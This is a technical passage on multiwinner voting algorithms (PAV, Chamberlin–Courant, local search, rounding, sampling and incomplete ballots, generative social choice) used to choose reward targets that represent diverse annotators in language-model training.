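Kraiczy and Elkind show that this threshold can make the search stop too early. In their example, 90 voters fill three seats, with 60 approving {c₁, c₂, c₃} and 30 approving {c₄, c₅}. If the search starts with the majority's three candidates, replacing one of them with c₄ gains 30 − 60/3 = 10 points. This is exactly n/k², so the search makes the swap. Now suppose four voters leave the large group and two leave the small one, and each of the six approves only themselves. The same swap gains 28 − 56/3, or about 9.3 points, so the search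 stops with the majority holding all three seats. This doesn't violate EJR+, because 28 voters are too few to claim a seat, but the swap would clearly make the committee more representative.

Developers could instead continue until no swap raises the score. Kraiczy and Elkind proved in 2024 that this can take a super-polynomial number of swaps, on the order of k^(log k) for k seats, if the search always makes the first improving swap in a fixed order. It is unknown whether always choosing the best swap avoids the problem, but in their experiments, taking the first improvement required checking fewer swaps overall. The lower bound hardly matters when there are only a few reward targets. With logarithms to base 2 and ignoring constants, k^(log k) is 512 for eight seats and about 20 trillion for 100.

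### Combining rounding with local search

Rounding gives a high score but can violate JR. Local search provides EJR+, but Peters and colleagues prove that it guarantees only two thirds of the best PAV score, even if it runs until no swap helps. In September 2026 they published a polynomial-time algorithm that has both advantages:

1. Find a fractional committee that maximises Σᵢ h(uᵢ), up to a tiny numerical error.
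2. Use pipage rounding to turn it into an actual committee.
3. Swap members as long as a swap raises the PAV score by at least 1/(2k²).

After step 2, the committee's score is at least 79 per cent of the best possible score, and step 3 can only raise it. The smaller threshold allows more swaps, but their number is still polynomial.

| Method | Guaranteed share of the best PAV score | Provides EJR+? | Polynomial time? |
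|---|---|---|---|
| Exact PAV | 100% | yes | no, unless P = NP |
| Rounding by Dudycz and colleagues | 79% | no, it can violate even JR | yes |
| Local search with threshold 1/(2k²) | 67% | yes | yes |
| Rounding, then local search | 79% | yes | yes |

The combined algorithm also provides weak Pareto optimality, meaning no other committee gives every annotator more approved members. Exact PAV is fully Pareto optimal, so no other committee gives anyone more approved members without giving someone else fewer. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees both full Pareto optimality and EJR+ in every election.

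Exact PAV has no advantage over the combined algorithm on another measure of efficiency. Annotators might object to a committee if a lottery over other committees would give all of them many more approved members on average. With either method, no lottery can multiply everyone's number of approved members by more than about 1.35, and Peters and colleagues prove that PAV can't guarantee a lower factor.

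### Getting closer when ballots are short or long

For some kinds of ballots, developers can get as close to the best CC score as they want by using the FPT algorithms in Skowron and Faliszewski's *Chamberlin--Courant Rule with Approval Ballots*. The method for short ballots keeps only the most approved candidates and then searches every committee that can be formed from them. According to *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues, 2025), keeping 2pk/(1 − β) + k candidates is enough to reach a share β of the best coverage if each ballot has at most p names.

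Suppose 3,603 annotators approve at most three profiles each, and a developer wants four winners with at least 90 per cent of the best possible coverage. It is enough to search the 244 most approved profiles, which takes about 14 seconds exhaustively, compared with eight days for all 3,603 profiles. But with 181 approvals per ballot and eight winners, the formula for how many profiles to keep gives 28,968, far more than there are.

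Long ballots help the greedy algorithm. If every participant approves at least 40 of 133 written principles, the average principle is approved by at least 40/133 of the participants not yet covered, so each greedy choice covers at least 30 per cent of them. After ten choices, at most 3 per cent of participants remain uncovered, so the exact optimum could cover only slightly more people.

Gupta and colleagues cover a wider class of elections that includes those with short ballots, and their method also works for PAV. It requires that, for some small d, no d annotators all approve the same d candidates, so the approval graph has no complete bipartite subgraph with d vertices on each side. If the best score is high, the algorithm keeps only the most approved candidates. If it is low, the algorithm looks for a large group of candidates in which every pair has the same supporters in common, and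 removes the one with the fewest supporters because another in the group can always take its place.

Gupta and colleagues prove that an algorithm can find a committee whose score is within a fraction ε of the best in time (dk/ε)^O(d²k) multiplied by a polynomial. This is probably too slow for training data. With d = 3, four seats and a permitted loss of 10 per cent, the simpler high-score method only applies if the score is above about 38 million, which would require tens of millions of annotators. Groups of like-minded annotators also make d large. For example, if 50 people approve the same 50 profiles, d is at least 51.

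### What extra seats can make up for

Developers may be able to compensate for an inexact method by training one more target. For the same class of elections, Gupta and colleagues give an FPT algorithm that finds a committee of k + 1 members scoring at least as well as the best committee of k. The algorithm first finds a k-member committee whose score is very close to the best, then lists a limited number of candidates with many supporters. They prove that either adding one of these candidates makes up the shortfall, or every best committee includes at least one of them. In the second case, the algorithm tries each listed candidate as a member and repeats the process for the remaining seats.

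If a similar method were fast enough in practice, a developer could train five targets instead of four without losing any score. Training would cost about 25 per cent more, though, so running an exact solver for a few hours would usually be cheaper.

One extra seat is not enough in general. Guruswami and Ren (2026), in *Almost Optimal FPT Inapproximability for k-SetCover*, show that when some k candidates cover everyone, finding a committee that covers everyone is W[1]-hard even if the committee may have about log m/log log m times k seats, where m is the number of candidates. GPT-6 Astra found the proof. Lin and Zheng (2026), in *Near-Logarithmic Inapproximability of Parameterized Set Cover*, prove a similar limit that also depends on the number of annotators.

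The greedy algorithm needs more extra seats, but it works for any ballots. By the same argument as before, 2k seats filled greedily cover at least 86 per cent as many people as the best k, and 3k seats cover at least 95 per cent. If k candidates can cover all of PRISM's 1,500 annotators, the greedy algorithm needs at most about 8.3 times as many seats.

### How large are the gaps in practice?

In the only measurement on votes about language models, the greedy method of Moondra and colleagues needed one more ranking than the exact method, so using it would mean training one more reward target.

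Lindeboom and colleagues tested greedy and local search algorithms for choosing eight statements on 18 datasets from Polis, a platform where people vote on each other's statements, and on 100 artificial elections. Most Polis participants had voted on only a small fraction of the statements, so the researchers first had to fill in the missing votes. On the Polis data, both algorithms covered about 80 per cent of participants on average. The researchers didn't compute the exact optimum, but it can't exceed 100 per cent, so the average loss is at most about 20 percentage points. On the artificial elections, the algorithms covered nearly everyone, so an exact method could gain little.

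The results also suggest that the choice of rule can matter a good deal. On average, the better of the two CC algorithms covered 8.6 per cent more Polis participants than local search for PAV, and 6.3 per cent more than plain approval voting.

The local search for CC differs from the one for PAV. Swapping members only to raise the CC score can get stuck at about half the best coverage. The algorithm therefore also gives some temporary credit for covering a person twice, because that person will still be covered after the next swap. This brings the guarantee back to almost 63 per cent. The guarantee still holds when developers set quotas, such as at least one reward target per language, whereas the greedy guarantee falls to 50 per cent.

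Szufa and colleagues compared greedy committees with the exact optimum, but for ranked ballots. In their version of CC, each voter's dissatisfaction is the number of candidates they rank above their favourite committee member, and the best committee has the lowest total. With 100 voters and 100 candidates, the greedy committee's total was on average 4 to 27 per cent above the minimum for most types of elections. It was 2.4 times the minimum in one type, where voters often copy earlier ballots. For that type, a method that starts with all candidates and removes one at a time produced a total only 19 per cent above the minimum. These percentages can't be converted into lost coverage, and they can be large just because the minimum is small.

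### What only the exact committee offers

The exact committee depends only on the ballots, the rule and the tie-breaking convention, so two teams that share these will elect the same reward targets even if they use different software. The result of local search can also depend on the starting committee. In Kraiczy and Elkind's second example, the search stops immediately whether it starts with {c₁, c₂, c₃} or {c₁, c₂, c₄}. Both committees provide EJR+ on the same ballots, but the 28 people who approve c₄ have an approved winner only in the second. A developer who wanted to leave them out could start the search from the first.

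A smaller threshold would solve the problem in this example, but other elections can have several committees that no single swap improves. Developers can limit manipulation by publishing the starting committee and the order of swaps before they collect votes. But people who lose out would then have to accept the result because it came from a published procedure, without being told that no other committee scores higher.

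Approximate results are also harder to challenge. Finding a higher-scoring committee refutes a developer's claim to have found the exact winner. If the developer promised only 79 per cent of the best score, it refutes the claim only when the developer's committee scores less than 79 per cent as much as the new one. For approximate CC, a developer can at least bound the possible shortfall with little computation. The best committee can't cover more people than the current one covers plus the sum of the k largest gains from adding a single candidate to it. In the example with twelve annotators, {x, p} covers ten and only q would add anyone, with two more, so no committee can cover more than twelve. The LP relaxation gives another bound, which is often tighter.

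Large minorities gain less from an exact solution than one might expect, because the combined algorithm provides EJR+, as exact PAV does. A developer who cares about proportional representation is better off with an approximate PAV committee of this kind than with an exact CC committee, since exact CC can violate EJR. The choice between exact and approximate methods matters more for smaller minorities. With four seats and 1,500 annotators, neither EJR+ nor JR protects a group of 374 people who agree on only one candidate. Whether such a group gets a target can depend on a small difference in score, and an approximate method may decide it differently from the exact rule.

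Greedy committees have one practical advantage over exact ones because they keep their existing members as they grow. In the example with twelve annotators, the best single target under CC is x, but the best pair is p and q. A developer who had already trained a model towards x and then found money for a second target would have to discard the first model to follow the exact rule. The greedy algorithm would keep x and add p, but this would leave two annotators uncovered.

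For a few responses or reward models, exact search takes at most minutes, so there is little reason to accept these drawbacks. For annotators' profiles, a developer can run the combined algorithm first and give its committee to an integer programming solver as a starting point. If the solver runs out of time, the developer still has a committee that satisfies EJR+.

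## Is an exact optimum meaningful when most approvals are missing?

Every algorithm discussed so far requires a complete table of which annotators approve which candidates, but in real feedback data most of the entries are missing. Community Alignment has 3,603 annotators and 2,582 shared prompts, or about 9.3 million annotator-prompt pairs. At ten annotators per prompt, only 25,820 pairs have been judged, or 0.3 per cent. Some prompts had more than ten annotators, but the median annotator made only 67 choices and so judged at most 2.6 per cent of the prompts.

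For an election on a single prompt, this means ten people vote and about 3,590 don't. With a long list of written principles, most people would vote on only part of the list. For example, when the online platform Polis hosted a discussion of ride-sharing rules in Taiwan, participants submitted 197 comments, and the average participant voted on about 5 per cent of them (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, 2022).

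When the candidates are reward models, no entries are missing, because a computer can compare every model with every annotator's recorded choices, but the entries are unreliable. Suppose approval again requires agreement with 14 of an annotator's 19 choices in PRISM. A reward model that agrees with the annotator 80 per cent of the time in the long run has a 16 per cent chance of not being approved, and one that agrees only 60 per cent of the time has a 16 per cent chance of being approved.

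### How far a sample of 1,000 can mislead

Coverage is easier to estimate when a random sample of people fill in complete ballots. If a committee covers 80 per cent of a population, its measured coverage among 1,000 sampled annotators has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or 1.26 points, so it will usually be within about 2.5 points of the truth.

That margin applies to one committee chosen in advance. With 100 candidates and five seats, a solver picks the highest of 75 million sample scores, so the winner's score is a biased estimate of its score in the population and is probably too high. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) treats this as overfitting, as when a machine learning model fits its training data too closely.

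A union bound limits the possible error. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that one committee's measured coverage is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). The chance that at least one of C committees is off by that much is at most C times as large. Setting this to 5 per cent gives:

ε = √(ln(2C/0.05)/(2n))

For 75 million committees and 1,000 annotators, ε is about 10 points. This bound is pessimistic because committees that share members tend to have similar errors. Cutting the list to 20 candidates would lower ε only to 8 points, since ε depends on the number of committees only through its logarithm.

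The gap between exact and greedy CC is often smaller than that, as in Lindeboom and colleagues' artificial elections, but a greedy committee of five can have a third less coverage than the best one.

A small lead may also be due to chance. Suppose the exact committee covers 810 of 1,000 annotators and the greedy one covers 800, with 60 annotators covered only by the exact committee and 50 only by the greedy one. The lead of 10 has a standard error of about √110, or 10.5. Developers could elect both committees using half of the annotators and compare them on the other half, which would at least remove the overfitting.

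None of this applies if the annotators are the whole electorate. If they represent a larger population, the margins above hold only if they were sampled at random, and volunteers and paid crowdworkers rarely are.

### How many ballots proportionality needs

Sampling error can also undo the representation guarantees. *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* (Kehne, 2026) studies how many random ballots a rule needs to find a committee that is proportional for the whole population. A committee provides JR if its coverage is within 1/k² of the best possible. With five seats, that is 4 percentage points, so every committee's measured coverage must be within 2 points of its true value. By the union bound, this takes about 27,000 annotators for 100 candidates, more than seven times as many as Community Alignment has.

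In general, this number grows like k⁵ log m, and Kehne proves that no method can reliably get that close to the best coverage with substantially fewer ballots. JR itself requires fewer, since Kehne's best algorithm provides even EJR+ with about k⁴ log m ballots, ignoring smaller factors. It computes the exact PAV winner on a fairly small sample, then tests swaps on fresh samples, first of several members at once and later of fewer. Exact optimisation is therefore a useful starting point here, though its result still needs to be improved by swaps.

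No sample is large enough under Droop JR, a slightly stricter standard that gives a claim to every group larger than n/(k + 1), where JR requires n/k. Suppose 26 people fill four seats and each approves one of five candidates. One candidate has six supporters and the others have five each. Only the group of six exceeds 26/5, so its candidate must win. If one of the six doesn't vote, all five candidates tie, and we can't tell from the other 25 ballots who must be elected. Exact CC always satisfies Droop JR for the ballots it counts, but this guarantees little for the people who didn't vote.

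Real elections seem to be much easier than the worst case. Kehne drew samples of 10 to 250 ballots from participatory budgeting elections in Warsaw and Amsterdam, with 500 samples of each size. PAV and other proportional rules found committees with JR and EJR+ from far fewer ballots than the theory requires, even though Kehne chose elections that looked difficult. CC did surprisingly badly on EJR+, often worse than plain approval voting.

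### Ballots with blanks

If people judge only a few candidates each, developers can estimate how popular each candidate is but may not learn how much the candidates' supporters overlap, which CC and PAV depend on. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, half of the voters approve only x and the other half approve y and z, so each candidate has 50 per cent support. With two seats, {x, y} covers everyone, while {y, z} covers only half of the voters and violates JR. If each voter judges only one candidate, the responses provide no way to distinguish x from y or z.

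Longer questionnaires help less than developers might expect. Suppose there are 100 candidates and each of 1,000 annotators judges 20 of them at random. About 38 annotators will have judged any given pair, but only one annotator in 4,900 judges all five members of a given committee. Developers can tell that an annotator is covered from a single approval, but they need the annotator's judgments of all five members to tell that the annotator isn't covered.

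Halpern and colleagues prove that if developers fix all the questions in advance, guaranteeing JR can take on the order of m¹¹ voters for some committee sizes. Their algorithm instead chooses questions as the votes come in. It keeps a provisional committee, shows each new participant its members along with some other candidates, and swaps in a candidate when the votes suggest that this would raise the PAV score. The number of voters then grows only like m log m, but the constants are so large that for 100 candidates, five seats and 20 questions per person, the proven bound is about 2 billion people.

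In practice, far fewer seem to be enough. The researchers tested a refined version, which asks about promising candidates more often, on 13 Polis discussions with 87 to 1,000 participants and 20 votes per participant. In 83 per cent of cases, its committee met a condition that guarantees EJR. The test relied on predicted votes because most of the real ones were missing.

Lindeboom and colleagues used the same approach for CC. The table shows the coverage their greedy and local search algorithms reached, as a share of what the same algorithms reached with complete and correct ballots.

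| Information from each participant | Share of full-information coverage |
|---|---|
| One set of 20 questions, on average | 85 to 95% |
| Complete ballots, one answer in ten wrong | 95 to 97% |
| One set of 20 questions, one answer in ten wrong | 70 to 80% |
| Five sets of 20 questions, one answer in ten wrong | 85 to 95% |

The theoretical bounds are again far more pessimistic. For one Polis dataset, the proven bound for local search would require each participant to answer about 700 million sets of questions.

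Developers can ask fewer questions when candidates lie on a known line, such as levels of caution. With the method in *Multiwinner Voting with Interval Preferences under Incomplete Information*, they can also ask whether everything a person approves lies between two points. The expected number of questions per person then grows with the logarithm of the number of seats and doesn't depend on the number of candidates. The method assumes that developers know roughly how opinions are distributed along the line. The resulting committee satisfies PJR+, which is weaker than EJR+. Under PJR+, if a group is large enough for ℓ seats and agrees on an unelected candidate, its members must approve at least ℓ winners between them, but no single member has to approve ℓ.

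Developers can't choose new questions for a finished dataset such as PRISM, but they can check what the recorded votes imply. *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information* (2021) gives efficient tests for whether a committee provides JR under at least one way of filling in the missing votes, or under every way. With very sparse data, the stricter test will nearly always fail. If 5 per cent of annotators have judged each candidate, at most 25 per cent have judged any member of a five-seat committee. The rest might reject all five members, and nearly all of them might approve the same excluded candidate. JR is violated if even a fifth of all annotators do both.

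### When annotators only compare pairs

Comparisons raise the same problem. Arena's ranking is a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a single score. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab and colleagues construct two populations that this method can't tell apart:

| Population | Share of users | Ranking of six models, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | a b c d e f |
| 1 | 40% | f e d c b a |
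| 2 | 10% each | a b c f d e; c b d f e a; c d a f b e; a e b f d c; b e d f a c; a d e f c b; a d e f b c; b c e f a d; b c e f d a; a c d f e b |

In both populations, for every pair of models, 60 per cent of users prefer the one that comes first alphabetically, so Bradley-Terry ranks the models from a to f. The top three include every user's favourite in population 2, but in population 1 they are the three models that 40 per cent of users like least.

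An exact solver can't fix this, because the pooled win rates don't determine which election to solve. If people approve only their favourite and there are two seats, CC should elect {a, f} in population 1, which covers everyone, and {a, b} in population 2, which covers 80 per cent. Several comparisons from the same person would help tell the populations apart, because in population 1 everyone who prefers f to a also prefers e to b.

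Haghtalab and colleagues aim for local stability, which allows at most 1/k of users to prefer any one excluded model to all k winners. In population 1, {a, b, c} fails because 40 per cent of users prefer f to all three, which exceeds the limit of 33 per cent.

The algorithm builds the committee in rounds. Each round computes a lottery over small committees that is nearly stable for the users not yet satisfied by earlier picks, then adds one committee from that lottery. Users compare the chosen models with others drawn from the lottery to determine who is satisfied. The added committees get smaller each round, as fewer users remain. Each user makes about k comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, and the number of users needed is polynomial in the number of models.

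The proven guarantee is weak. With k winners, the share of users who prefer an excluded model to the whole committee is at most slightly more than 16/k. This is no restriction for 16 or fewer winners, and developers would usually want fewer reward targets than that. For a full ranking, in which the top k must be stable for every k, the bound is four times larger.

The simulations are more encouraging. The researchers took 20 models from Arena and simulated users whose rankings cluster around the Bradley-Terry rankings for 20 categories of prompts. When users stayed close to their category's ranking, the overall Bradley-Terry ranking violated local stability for the top four and the top five. With moderate variation, it violated local stability only for the top five. The researchers' two ranking methods were stable at every length and level of variation tested. The researchers had to simulate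 users because their algorithms choose which pairs to show and so can't run on Arena's existing votes. They also assume that each person's ranking is fixed, though someone may prefer one language model for code and another for poetry.

### Filling the blanks with predictions

Developers could instead train a model to predict the missing approvals and run an exact solver on the completed table. Halpern and colleagues mention this option but doubt that it can give worst-case guarantees like theirs. The solver would find the best committee for the predicted approvals, which may differ from the annotators' real ones.

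Suppose a model predicts the ballots of the nine annotators from the earlier example, where six approve {a, b}, two approve {c} and one approves {d}. Its only error is to predict that the two annotators who approve c, because they want long answers, also approve the short answer a. Exact CC then elects {a, d}, which covers all nine predicted ballots but only seven of the actual ones. Electing {a, c} would have covered eight. A model that favours the majority's taste when it has little information would make this kind of mistake, and the answer the minority wants would no longer be a training target.

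Random mistakes also distort the scores. If each predicted entry independently has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, an annotator who rejects all five members of a committee still has a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of appearing to be covered. Current error rates are probably higher than 10 per cent. The low-rank reward model that Bose and colleagues tested on PRISM picked the wrong response 29 per cent of the time, although predicting which response someone prefers differs from predicting whether they approve of one.

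### One approval can replace every winner

The winning committee can be fragile even when the approval table is nearly perfect. Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek (2026) prove in *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* that adding, removing or moving a single approval can replace the entire committee under CC, PAV and their greedy versions. Under plain approval voting, one such change replaces at most one member.

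This can happen when two different ways of dividing the annotators work almost equally well. Suppose there are two seats and four reward targets: p (cautious), q (permissive), x (brief) and y (detailed). Of 1,001 annotators, 250 approve {p, x}, 250 {p, y}, 250 {q, x} and 250 {q, y}, and one approves only p. The committee {p, q} covers all 1,001 and wins under both rules. If the last annotator approves x instead of p, {x, y} wins, and the developer would train a brief model and a detailed one instead of a cautious model and a permissive one.

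The change hardly affects coverage, though, because {x, y} already covered 1,000 people before it. Fragile winners therefore matter more to someone who wants a reproducible or legitimate result than to someone who only wants high coverage. Even with an exact solver, two teams that recruit different annotators may elect different committees.

Faliszewski and colleagues also show that finding the smallest number of changes that would alter the result is NP-hard for both rules. A developer with an exact solver can get a lower bound more easily by forbidding the winning committee, solving the election again and measuring the winner's lead. One changed approval shifts any committee's score by at most one point, so erasing a 30-point lead takes at least 15 changes. The developer can also forbid each member of the winning committee to see how well an entirely different committee would do.

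### Proposing a committee and waiting for objections

*Learning Proportional Committees from Violation Feedback* (Connor, 2026) avoids collecting ballots. A developer proposes a committee, and any group with too little representation can object by naming an excluded candidate whom all its members approve. The developer then revises the committee and tries again. The number of rejected proposals has a limit that depends only on the number of seats.

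For PJR+, the developer keeps every named candidate in all later proposals, and at most k proposals are rejected. Objecting groups are large, so only a limited number can be disjoint, and a group that overlaps with earlier ones already approves some of the candidates those groups named. No method can guarantee fewer than k rejections.

EJR+ takes longer, because the developer sometimes has to drop a candidate that an earlier group named. If objectors also reveal who belongs to their group, at most k²(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) proposals fail, or 33 for four seats. Local search for PAV has the same limit on swaps, for the same reason. If objectors name only the candidate, the developer can remove a random committee member each time, and the limit still holds on average.

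Four rounds of objections sound manageable for four reward targets, but Connor assumes that objections are truthful and that someone always objects when a violation exists. Annotators who work alone wouldn't know that hundreds of others share their complaint. An auditor with everyone's ballots could find out, but then the developer would need the ballots after all. People would also have to see what each proposed target leads to, perhaps as sample responses, before judging it. The process ends with a proportional committee, which may not have the highest PAV score.

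### What an exact solver still adds

One argument for exact solvers is that they at least remove one source of error. If a committee serves people badly, the developer knows that the fault lies in the ballots, the approval threshold or the rule, whereas with local search it could also lie in the starting committee.

An exact solver helps most when developers want to measure errors that don't come from the solver. They can draw 1,000 annotators at random from the original 1,000, with repeats allowed, elect a new committee, and repeat this 100 times. If a reward target wins a seat in 95 of the 100 elections, that seat probably doesn't depend on a few individuals. With an exact solver and a fixed tie-breaking rule, every change in the winners comes from the change in annotators. Electing four of 389 reward models under CC takes at most about a minute and a half by exhaustive search, so 100 elections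 take less than three hours on one core. Resampling doesn't reveal bias in who was recruited or in the predictions that filled in missing approvals.

The reply is less convincing for eight seats and the profiles of 3,603 annotators, where a single exact solution might take days or never finish. A developer who could pay for that much computation would probably learn more by spending the money on asking the annotators further questions.

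## What if the reward targets must be learned, not picked from a list?

Every method so far starts from a list of m candidates. Developers often have no such list, because any response, written principle or reward function could be a target. A vocabulary of a million words allows 10³⁰⁰ sequences of 50 words, and a reward model with continuous parameters can take infinitely many forms. Nobody could write down the approvals for so many candidates, so an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in m doesn't help.

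CC and PAV still make sense without a list of candidates, because both depend only on which annotators approve each winner. However many candidates exist, n annotators can form at most 2ⁿ groups of supporters. But a developer doesn't know which groups have a candidate they would all approve, or what that candidate would be. Researchers therefore replace the list with a way to produce a good candidate for a given group, usually by having a language model write a statement or by training a reward model.

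### Asking for statements instead of listing them

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, designed an election in which every possible statement is a candidate. It relies on two kinds of query, which a language model answers in practice:

- A discriminative query asks how highly a particular annotator would rate a particular statement.
- A generative query asks for a new statement that suits part of a group. Given a group and a number r, the ideal answer is the statement whose r-th highest rating in the group is as high as possible.

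With k seats and n annotators, the election then works like this:

1. Ask for the statement that n/k of the remaining annotators would rate as highly as possible.
2. Give it a seat, assign it to the n/k annotators who rate it highest, and remove them.
3. Repeat until all the seats are full.

This resembles the greedy algorithm for CC, except that it removes only n/k people after choosing each winner, even if many more like that winner. A view that 60 per cent of annotators share can therefore win three of five seats. As under Monroe's rule, each target represents about the same number of people.

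If the queries are answered perfectly, the committee satisfies balanced justified representation (BJR), which is stronger than JR. A violation would be a group of at least n/k annotators who all rate some statement at θ or higher but all rate their assigned statements below θ. If such a group existed, all its members would still be present at the start of the first round that removes one of them. At least n/k of the remaining annotators would then rate the group's statement at θ or higher, so the query would return a statement that at least n/k of them rate that highly. Everyone assigned to the returned statement would therefore rate it at θ or higher, including the removed group member, which is a contradiction. This guarantee covers even statements nobody has thought of yet, which no election from a fixed list can do.

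The loop needs only k generative queries, but each one requires a hard search over groups of annotators, which replaces the search over committees. A language model has to read about every annotator in the group, so its context window limits how many a query can cover. Fish and colleagues prove that if a query can cover at most (n/k)(1 − 1/k) annotators, no number of queries can guarantee even JR. Somewhat larger queries may not help much. With 1,500 annotators and ten seats, a group needs 150 members to claim a seat. If each query can cover up to 187 people, an eighth of the total, a method still needs at least 54,000 generative queries to guarantee JR in every election. With 3,603 annotators and queries that cover up to 450, that minimum rises to about 2 trillion.

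These bounds come from artificial elections in which every small group has a statement that appeals to its members and nobody else. Real opinions probably have more structure. Fish and colleagues measure this structure with the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of people such that, for every subset of them, exactly the people in that subset rate some statement above some threshold. If people and statements are points in three-dimensional space and people prefer nearby statements, d is 4. For statements of 50 words, d is at most about 1,000, because it can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible statements.

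The number of annotators each query has to cover then grows like k⁴(d + log k), regardless of how many people take part. This is still a large number, since k⁴d alone is 2,500 with five seats (k = 5) and d = 4, and the theorem also has an unspecified constant.

### How well did the statements represent people?

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues tested the method on abortion policy, using GPT-4o to answer the queries. One hundred US residents described their views in writing, and the method produced five statements. Three were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in cases of special hardship.

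A new sample of 100 residents then rated the statements. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating, and 84 of the 100 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The figure was 78 for a much simpler method, in which GPT-4o read all the original responses and wrote five statements in one go. A difference of six people in a single trial could be due to chance.

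GPT-4o's predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. The model wrote good compromise statements for a given group but struggled to find groups whose members could agree, so the researchers used clustering for that step. To guard against such weaknesses, they suggest that participants also vote on each other's statements. If one of those statements reveals a BJR violation, the developer should reject the committee.

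*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) gives a guarantee that allows for wrong answers. Suppose predicted ratings can be off by one level, and a generated statement always has at least 80 per cent as many supporters as the best one. A group then has a claim only if it is 25 per cent larger than before and its members' ratings fall more than two levels short. No method can tolerate rating errors better. The paper also replaces the fixed number of seats with a limit on total length, so a small group can get a short statement of its own.

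They tested their system, PROSE, on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on 41 suggestions for improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. They limited the statements to about 160 words in total, or two to four words per person. They compared PROSE with clustering, two kinds of single prompt, and a version of PROSE with five statements of any length. Satisfaction is on a scale from 1 to 6. To look for violations, they sampled 100 statements that PROSE had generated while running and checked how many would give some group a valid complaint.

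| Dataset | Satisfaction, PROSE | Satisfaction, alternatives | Violations, PROSE | Violations, alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, all ratings equally common | 3.42 | 2.58 to 3.14 | 19% | 30 to 68% |
| Birth control, extreme and middle ratings only | 3.87 | 2.77 to 3.28 | 14% | 23 to 41% |
| Obesity drug | 3.39 | 2.75 to 3.20 | 10% | 17 to 39% |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 | 2.54 to 3.06 | 5% | 13 to 37% |

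PROSE had the highest average satisfaction on every dataset, and 14 of the 16 differences were statistically significant. But all of its committees had violations, so the guarantee for perfect queries did not hold in practice. The satisfaction scores came from GPT-4o, prompted differently from the version inside PROSE, rather than from the people who had written the texts.

Both studies used a model from 2024, and a current one would probably answer the queries better. Their topics also differed from reward targets, although Boehmer and colleagues mention an earlier pilot that produced five statements about how far chatbots should adapt to their users. Developers could use such statements as written principles.

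### A new committee for every prompt

PROSE took between 31 and 65 minutes per dataset, which is acceptable once per training run but not every time a user asks a question. Simulation-augmented generation, proposed in 2026, is meant to run whenever a user asks about a contested issue. It simulates how members of a relevant population would respond and combines their views into one answer. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studies which people to simulate, because a developer might prepare simulations of 1,000 people but have time to query only ten per prompt.

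Their standard, reward PJR+, adapts PJR+ from approvals to rewards. For any group of at least ℓ · n/k people and any unchosen response c, let t be the lowest reward that anyone in the group gets from c. Reward PJR+ requires that at least ℓ of the chosen responses each give someone in the group a reward of t or more. Because this applies at every t, developers don't have to pick an approval threshold.

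A simple rule always satisfies this condition. Everyone starts with a budget of 1, and the rule gradually lowers an approval threshold from the highest reward. As soon as the supporters of an unchosen response have n/k left between them, that response wins and they pay n/k. If a group had a valid complaint about c, it would have helped to pay for at most ℓ − 1 winners by the time all its members approved c, so it would still have at least n/k, enough to buy c. With 1,000 people and 1,000 responses, the rule takes about 10 million steps, or a hundredth of a second.

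Generating 1,000 responses would take far longer than that. The system therefore uses a small model to predict where each person's response would lie in an embedding, a map that places similar viewpoints close together. It holds the election on these predictions and then queries only the winners. The theory represents people and responses as directions, and a person's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two. If the simulations are off by up to α and the predictions by up to η, an angle of β in the guarantee grows to β + 2α + 4η. With a simulation error of 10 degrees and a prediction error of 5 degrees, an angle of 20 degrees becomes 60, so a group whose members could all have had a reward of 0.94 is guaranteed only 0.5.

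Kraiczy and colleagues tested the method on simulations of 310 participants in an online discussion about US campus protests and 300 Reddit users who comment on personal dilemmas. For committees of three to ten, the method satisfied the distance version of the condition on more prompts than random selection or k-means, a standard clustering method. All three did worse as the committees grew, perhaps because smaller groups then have claims and prediction errors affect smaller groups more. The researchers compared the winners with the other simulated responses, not with real people's views, so the test did not measure errors in the simulations.

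Simulating a sample instead of the whole population weakens the guarantee further. By the paper's formula, about 9,000 people can stand in for eight billion when the system picks ten responses, with a 95 per cent chance of success for a given prompt. But to have a claim, a group must then exceed the usual minimum size by four percentage points of the population, and the guaranteed angle becomes up to four times as wide.

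### Matching how often annotators disagree

Developers can also learn the reward functions directly. Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of reward models for pairwise calibration. If 70 per cent of annotators prefer one response to another, reward models with 70 per cent of the weight should prefer it too. For two responses to the same prompt, let p be the share of annotators who prefer the first and q the total weight of the reward models that do. An ensemble is ε-calibrated if the average of (q − p)² over prompts and pairs of responses is at most ε.

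A few reward functions are enough for approximate calibration. Suppose a developer picks k annotators at random and gives each one's reward function a weight of 1/k. On any pair, q then has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some choice of k annotators must do at least as well as the average, so 1/(4ε) reward functions are enough for an error of ε, regardless of the number of annotators or possible responses. Five reward functions give an error of 0.05, or a typical gap of 22 percentage points between q and p, and 25 reduce the gap to 10 points.

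A lottery among annotators needs no optimisation, which is a strong argument against elections. But nobody knows any annotator's complete reward function. Halpern and colleagues therefore train the first reward model to match the observed shares, train each further one on the error that remains, and adjust the weights after each step. The method doesn't require knowing who made which choice, or assuming that people who agree about medical answers will agree about political ones.

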